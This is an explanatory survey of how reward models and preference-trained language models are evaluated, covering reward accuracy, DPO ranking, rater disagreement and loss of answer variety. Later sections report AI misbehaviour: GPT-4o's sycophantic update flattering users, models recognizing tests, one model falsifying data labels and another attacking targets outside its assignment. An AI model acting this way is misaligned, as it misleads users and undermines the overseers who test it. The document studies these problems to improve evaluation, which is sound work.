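### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Developers want a reward model that produces a good language model. The direct test would be to train a language model with each candidate, but that is expensive, so they measure the candidates' accuracy instead. How well accuracy predicts the result of training depends on how the reward model will be used.

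A reward model's benchmark score best predicts its usefulness in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from 16 answers by a Tülu 3 model on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Best-of-N sampling is nearly the same task as the benchmark's, and the language model doesn't change in response to the reward model's scores.

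A reward model can also label pairs for DPO. Frick and colleagues tested this use with nine reward models and one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a randomly drawn lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The researchers trained one copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes. The copies' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four copies did no better than the original, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model.

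Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 chat models in the PPE data had almost no correlation with the ratings, although makers of judge benchmarks usually cite this kind of agreement. A model that ranks chatbots well may still be a poor source of training labels, because DPO learns from individual pairs and errors on different pairs don't cancel out. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.80.

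This is the strongest evidence for accuracy, since people judged the final models. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation was also the highest among many combinations of metric and topic, and picking the highest tends to inflate the estimate. Frick and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning may have different requirements.

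Later studies suggest that it does. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on a Tülu 3 model with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Before PPO, the average was 54.1. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all did about equally well, with averages near the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. The runs may have differed more than these averages show, because the study reports each run's best checkpoint, so a run that peaked and then declined looks the same as one that stayed at its peak.

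Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu model despite a top benchmark score, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than use the published reward model directly. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

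*R-Align* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train Qwen3-8B. Generative reward models are language models that write out a judgment. The two had similar accuracy on RewardBench 2, on PPE's human votes and on a third benchmark. Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B. When it was trained with RRM-32B, its reward also rose steadily, but its average score on general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following collapsed.

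### Reward variance and harmless errors

Accuracy uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them, because each update depends on how far an answer's reward is above or below the average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure those distances with reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

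Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the language model generates independently. The variance is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers that this language model is likely to generate.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write four answers, listed from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125, so the training updates hardly favor the best answer. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It ranks three of the six pairs wrongly, but the variance of its scores is about 775 times as high, so the updates strongly favor the best answer.

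Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. This limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. The proof covers training that takes small steps along the exact gradient of the objective. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold in practice for GRPO too.

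To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models on a common scale. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the "true" reward in place of people. These are some of the reward models they compared:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
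| Trained on half own, half stored answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of the true reward was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

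The negative figure doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, since the correlations cover only six reward models, and one of them, the squeezed version of the true reward, combined perfect accuracy with low variance by design. High variance isn't enough on its own either. In a further experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. The best of the four also differed between language models, which a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show.

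*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reward model's mistakes matter. Some have little effect because the language model almost never writes the wrongly scored answers, or because those answers still score below average and training moves away from them. Other mistakes help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the rest −1. When the mediocre answer started out much more likely than the best one, training first concentrated on it and then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 removed this delay.

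Their "harm-aware" accuracy ignores some of the harmless mistakes. It counts a pair as right when

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\, \bar V(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of the language model's own answers to the prompt. The measure costs more than ordinary accuracy because the language model has to write those answers, but much less than a training run. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. Even so, no version's correlation with the gain reached 0.4, and some were negative. The pattern was similar when they computed accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT judge compared the trained models' answers.

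The evidence therefore supports using accuracy to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among good ones for reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model the "proxy gap". It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do, so matching the test more closely to the intended use may narrow the gap.

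### Which features a reward model rewards

An accuracy figure also doesn't reveal why a reward model favors the answers it does. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, address this with a regression. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the answers in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that a reward model might pick up by accident. The regression is

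$$r(x,y) = a_x + \sum_k b_k\, f_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $a_x$ is a constant for each prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the reward that the features don't explain. The coefficient $b_k$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

Training an open reward model on Anthropic's data raised its coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, reversing a preference for harmful text. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.81 still gives an answer a 69% chance of being preferred.

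The reward model's agreement with the human raters rose from 57% to 74% of pairs. It went from wrong to right on 26% of pairs, went from right to wrong on 8%, and was wrong both times on 18%. The last two groups add up to the 26% of its training dataset on which the final reward model disagreed with the raters. Revel and colleagues call this disagreement alignment resistance.

Some of these disagreements probably reflect doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human rater on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. A reward model that reached 100% accuracy on this dataset would have learned the raters' mistakes as well as their preferences. Other errors come from the reward model, since rewriting answers in a more positive tone made it disagree with the raters more often. The two versions had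 only 435 million parameters, so the coefficients may not carry over to current reward models. But the method needs only scores and labeled text, so a developer could apply it to any reward model at any stage of training.

### Ranking accuracy and the alignment gap

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models trained on preferences rank answers as people do, giving higher probabilities to the ones people chose. They used open models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. On most common preference datasets, the models' ranking accuracy was below 60%. The main exception was a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, where most of the models reached about 94% after length normalization, with or without preference training.

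DPO hardly changed how these two models ranked answers. On the test set of Anthropic's data, Zephyr's length-normalized accuracy went from 49.5% before DPO to 50.9% after it, and Tülu 2's went from 51.8% to 51.4%. The models may not have been trained on that dataset, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that DPO failed to teach them the preferences in its training data.

Chen and colleagues therefore worked out how accurate a model could be if training succeeded completely. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. If a share $\alpha$ of all raters prefer the chosen answer and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best model $\pi^*$ satisfies

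$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is above 1. In the example with log-probabilities of −60 and −50, the reference model's ratio is $e^{-10}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, which makes the chosen answer 48 times as likely as the rejected one. If only 60% prefer it, the factor is 58, and the rejected answer is still about 380 times as likely as the chosen one. Even perfect training would leave that ranking wrong, because the objective also rewards staying close to the reference model.

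Computing the idealized accuracy requires several ratings per pair, which the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset, has. Because the result depends on $\beta$, the idealized figures below are medians over a range of values:

| Model | Length-normalized accuracy, actual | Idealized | Raw accuracy, actual | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
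| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues call this difference the alignment gap. It ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points, which is probably an overestimate. The formula requires the share of all possible raters who prefer an answer, but the dataset has only a few raters per pair, and the calculation treats a preference as almost certain when those few agree. If 70% of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it 24% of the time. In the example above, the formula would then predict that training corrects the ranking, but it wouldn't predict this from the true share of 70%. The idealized figures also assume training on these same pairs.

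A further experiment avoids both problems by measuring ranking accuracy on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset and tracked individual pairs. The loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew, mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. By the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the models initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

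The reason lies in the loss. Let $c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}$, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_c, y_r) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall to 0.31, so the 0.47 in the example isn't low enough. With $c = 50$, it has to fall to 0.007. DPO puts less weight on a pair as its margin grows, and by that point the pair has almost no influence on the updates. Gaps of this size are more common between long answers because differences in log-probability add up over tokens. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. A developer can compute $c$ for every pair before training to find out which rankings DPO is unlikely to correct.

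### Ranking accuracy and win rate

A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. To test whether it can substitute for win rate, they measured both at checkpoints of a Pythia 2.8B model during one epoch of DPO. For win rate, a GPT-4 judge compared the model's answers to 500 training prompts with a baseline's answers.

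Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model had more influence.

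One speculative explanation is that training a model far from its reference sacrifices some of its general ability to write in exchange for wider margins on stored pairs. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset, but it does show that answers can get better or worse as ranking accuracy rises, depending on how far training has gone. A developer who sees only the ranking accuracy can't tell which is happening.

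### Ranking many answers at once

A preference pair tests a model on only two of the many answers it could write. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend ranking accuracy to longer lists in *HEAL*. They collected more than eight answers from various language models for each of 2,985 prompts, a set they call UniHypoBench. They then compared two orderings of each list, one by the tested model's probabilities and one by the scores of a reward model, usually ArmoRM.

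Their version of ranking accuracy uses Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If $C$ pairs of answers are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Eight answers form 28 pairs. If both rankings order 21 of them the same way, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the ranking accuracy is 75%. Random orderings average 50% accuracy.

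A second measure, preference strength correlation, is the Pearson correlation between the language model's probabilities and the reward scores. It depends on the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order. If the reward model scores three answers 9, 8 and 1, a language model that ranks them correctly but gives the second a probability barely above the third's gets a lower correlation than one whose probabilities are spaced like the scores.

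Huo and colleagues applied both measures to DPO and two variants, ORPO and SimPO, that do without a reference model. For a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, no method changed raw ranking accuracy by more than about 0.1 points. The results for Llama 3 8B were more varied (raw accuracy first, then length-normalized):

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UniHypoBench | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
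| Before preference training | 54.2% / 49.8% | 47.4% / 50.8% | 53.1% / 49.9% |
| After DPO | 54.2% / 47.7% | 49.3% / 55.8% | 64.6% / 59.9% |
| After ORPO | 52.7% / 48.4% | 48.4% / 53.3% | 63.3% / 64.5% |
| After SimPO | 63.6% / 73.3% | 53.3% / 66.5% | 66.7% / 71.5% |

All three methods improved on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training, but only SimPO improved much on UniHypoBench. Huo and colleagues credit SimPO with gains of over 10% on every dataset. For the raw figures, this is true only of relative increases, since two of the three gains are below 10 points. With length normalization, all three gains are well above 10 points.

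SimPO's success fits Chen and colleagues' account of DPO. SimPO trains the average log-probability per token directly, so the reference model's wrong rankings don't hinder it. But ORPO has no reference model either, and its accuracy on UniHypoBench fell slightly, so removing the reference model can't fully explain SimPO's success.

*HEAL* states in its abstract that current methods "can effectively capture preferences provided by proxy models" (the reward models that label the data), but its list of findings includes a significant learning gap and difficulty with preference strength. The results in its table support the abstract's claim for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, but for the other methods only on UltraFeedback. The results for preference strength follow the same pattern. On UniHypoBench, SimPO raised the raw correlation from 0.12 to 0.50, while DPO reached 0.14 and ORPO fell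 to 0.08.

Another test used answers sampled from the Llama models themselves, which avoids judging a model on text it is unlikely to write. DPO left raw ranking accuracy at 56%, and SimPO raised it to 61.5%.

The models also learned preferences specific to one reward model. When Huo and colleagues used a different reward model instead of ArmoRM as the standard, raw accuracy on UniHypoBench fell from 51.7% before preference training to 49.5% after SimPO training.

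The results were similar with human ratings. Raw ranking accuracy against people's helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 was 46.6% before preference training, 47.3% after DPO, 48.2% after ORPO and 44.8% after SimPO. SimPO had moved the model closest to the reward model's ranking, but it moved it slightly away from the human one. Length may explain part of this, because raw probabilities tend to rank longer answers lower, and these models ranked the answers that people rated as more verbose near the bottom.

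Huo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reward models can replace human raters when money is short. In the comparison they base this on, the untrained model has an accuracy of 66.8% against ArmoRM, but in their main results it has 47.4% on HelpSteer2. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the human ratings are the better guide, and by those ratings none of the three methods taught the model to rank answers as people do.

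## What scores on finished answers leave out

To produce a win rate, a judge reads one answer from each model to each test prompt, once. Even if the judge is unbiased, the win rate can't show which people disagreed, how varied a model's answers are, whether an answer helped the user in the end, or how the model behaves outside tests.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters always want concise answers and 40% always want detailed ones. A model that always writes concisely then has a 60% win rate against one that always writes in detail. It would have the same win rate if every rater preferred its answers on 60% of prompts, but then everyone would get a mixture of better and worse answers. In the first case, 40% of users get the wrong style every time.

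Serving both groups can lower the score. If a model can't identify which group a user belongs to and writes concisely 60% of the time, its detailed answers tie with the opponent's and its win rate is 56% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50%). A developer choosing by win rate would pick the model that ignores the minority. A model that matched its style to each user's preference would do better than either, at 80% (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%), but only if the users were the judges. A judge model that always chose the concise answer would give the always-concise model 100%.

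Preference training favors the majority even more strongly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when people's preferences conflict, both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback vastly over-represent those of the majority. If the reference model is equally likely to write in either style and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula behind Chen and colleagues' idealized ranking accuracy makes concise answers 58 times as likely as detailed ones, so about 98% of the answers are concise. Developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and only a $\beta$ of 1 would reproduce the 60/40 split. If the training data contains only majority verdicts, the minority's preference doesn't appear in it.

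*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the effect also accumulates over several traits. If people split 60/40 independently on length, formality and tone, a model that follows the majority on each suits only 22% of users on all three.

With more than two styles, there may be no majority choice to follow. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, who favored concise, detailed and technical answers. Suppose three such groups have these full rankings:

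| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concise | Technical | Detailed |
| 2 | Detailed | Concise | Technical |
| 3 | Technical | Detailed | Concise |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer concise answers to technical ones, two-thirds prefer technical to detailed, and two-thirds prefer detailed to concise. No set of ratings can reproduce these preferences, because concise would have to rate both above and below detailed. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three styles the same rating and predicts an even split for every comparison. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are added together. These raters violate the standard model's assumption, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism.

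One reply is that much disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, and took majority verdicts from random groups of five raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some apparent differences in values may therefore come from people who have no settled opinion. But removing those people would favor stricter verdicts, because the consistent raters also judged harm more strictly.

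Noise does not explain all disagreement between raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that how to treat a minority view also depends on why the developer asked people. Discarding outliers makes sense if raters are only applying the designers' own judgment to more cases, but if they represent a population, it discards part of what the developer wanted to learn.

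If developers know who cast each vote, they can recover some of the lost information by reporting a separate win rate for each group of raters.

### Variety among a model's answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured how post-training changed the variety of answers from OLMo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 models, on 15 tasks. Another network converted each answer into an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of $K = 16$ answers:

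$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

$D$ is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. A related measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16.

On story-writing prompts, full post-training lowered the Vendi score from the base model's 6.9 to about 2.6 and reduced $D$ by 63%. A GPT-4.1-mini judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The stories' wording became more varied even though their content became more alike. For one of the models, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who checked only vocabulary would have concluded that variety had increased.

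A win rate can't detect a loss of variety because each comparison uses only one answer from the model. Sixteen near-copies of a good story score as well as sixteen different stories of the same quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this loss follows from the training objective. Maximizing reward concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the KL penalty only limits how far this goes, so an answer that people like almost as much can nearly disappear.

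A loss of variety may not matter to someone who reads one answer, but it does to someone who wants ten story ideas or a developer who runs a model several times on a hard problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the OLMo 3 Think model solved 87.7% on the first attempt and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts each, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. Which model is better depends on how many answers the user will take, and a score based on single answers covers only users who take one.

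The narrowing is easiest to defend where the lost answers were wrong. For tasks with verifiable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On mathematics, 57 to 64% remained. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so almost all of the lost variety there came from wrong answers. Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the same check can't show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

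Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' answers with that of the texts they were meant to match. Some models varied too little and others too much, and supervised fine-tuning moved both groups towards the target. The result covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the paper cites evidence that preference optimization reduces variety. Still, it suggests judging a model's variety by how closely it matches that of the people it imitates, since a model can vary more than they do.

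### Immediate approval and later benefit

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its review.

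The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

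Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results rather than the testers' impressions.

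After two days of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of immediate reaction that the new reward signal came from. A user told that a rash business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, but will find out only months later whether the plan was good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

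OpenAI also changed its review process so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release even when the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It published no figures from the original evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how strong the favorable evidence was.

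OpenAI's review failed because it didn't score answers for sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that judging answers is the wrong approach. The testers who sensed a problem had been reading answers, and a sycophancy evaluation scores answers too. Developers have since begun checking for more properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, which a judge model scores on several dozen properties, including sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

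Correcting one fault can also produce its opposite. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more inclined to discourage or moralize. When a judge model rates an answer as good for the user, it is predicting a later benefit, which researchers could confirm only by following real users over time.

### Models that recognize a test

A test score is useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or for signs of recognition in its activations.

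In 2025 Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so it didn't trust the model's behavior there to represent what it would do in reality. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work that found Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test.

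Larger models seem to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the activations of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rose with size along a power law.

In 2026 the problem spread to outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited evaluation awareness as a reason that it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, as Ivanov notes. Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes its findings along with OpenAI's own:

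| Model and setting | Share of samples with remarks about being tested |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's simulation of real use | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same simulation | 9.6% |
| The real use on which OpenAI based the simulation | 0.76% |

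In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Despite this large difference, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware that it was being evaluated and the testing period was short.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes that nothing around it is real. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how far this influenced the attacks. Since the direction of the error is unknown, an evaluator can't simply subtract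 a correction from the score.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested probably underestimates its awareness of evaluations. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's awareness was significant and not always verbalized. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, the model's activations indicated that it privately considered it might be in a test. In one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave sound advice to an emotionally dependent user while its activations represented the exchange as a graded exercise, though neither the prompts nor its replies mentioned grading.

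*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs that six open models recognized tests, both in their activations and in their responses. In every model, a simple classifier that read the activations distinguished test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random pair of the two correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts, and the classifier's score hardly predicted which responses contained one.

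The classifier may have partly detected differences in subject and style, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from ordinary chats. The results for OLMo 3 suggest that the behavior develops mainly during SFT. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.5% in the base model to 3.7% after SFT, then changed little.

The most promising response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model, Astra, continue from there. A judge model asked to pick the real continuation chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had remarked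 on being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of safety and honesty. It doesn't show that models write better answers when they recognize a preference benchmark, so it isn't enough on its own to discount a win rate. It is a stronger reason for caution when a developer uses scores on finished answers to decide whether a model is honest or safe.

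### Equal scores with different causes

A final score also can't identify what produced it. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of OLMo 3 that started from the same base model. Think learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The table gives the change in $D$ at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks:

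| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two finished models are almost equally uniform, and stories from both beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so the final scores don't show that the models lost variety at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss of variety occurred in SFT, where its example answers came from only two other models, while a large part of Instruct's occurred in DPO. A developer who wanted to restore variety would start with the SFT data for Think and look at DPO as well for Instruct.

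The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also had an extra round of training. Its SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. The comparison does show that models can end up similar after different training. In the extreme case, if two models assign the same probability as each other to every answer, any score computed from their answers has the same expected value for both, however large the test.

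Experiments on finished models can still rule out some causes. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning format was limiting the variety of their answers. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but variety didn't recover, so the format wasn't responsible. But they needed the intermediate models, which OLMo's developers had released, to find the stage at which the variety disappeared.

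### PROFILE and the reasons behind a preference

It is possible to learn more from answers than a single score conveys. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced PROFILE, a method for comparing which qualities people and models favor. It covers 13 factors, such as length, fluency and the number of facts, and gives each one a score:

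$$\tau(f) = \frac{C_f - D_f}{C_f + D_f + T_f}$$

$C_f$ is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of factor $f$, $D_f$ the number in which it has less, and $T_f$ the number of ties. If the longer answer is preferred in 60 of 100 pairs, the shorter in 25, and the other 15 are ties, length scores 0.35.

Oh and colleagues take human preferences from existing datasets. To get a model's preferences when it writes, they ask it to produce answers that deserve each grade from 1 to 5, and count the answer with the higher target grade as preferred. This shows what the model does differently when asked for a better answer. They then rank the factors for people and for the model, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

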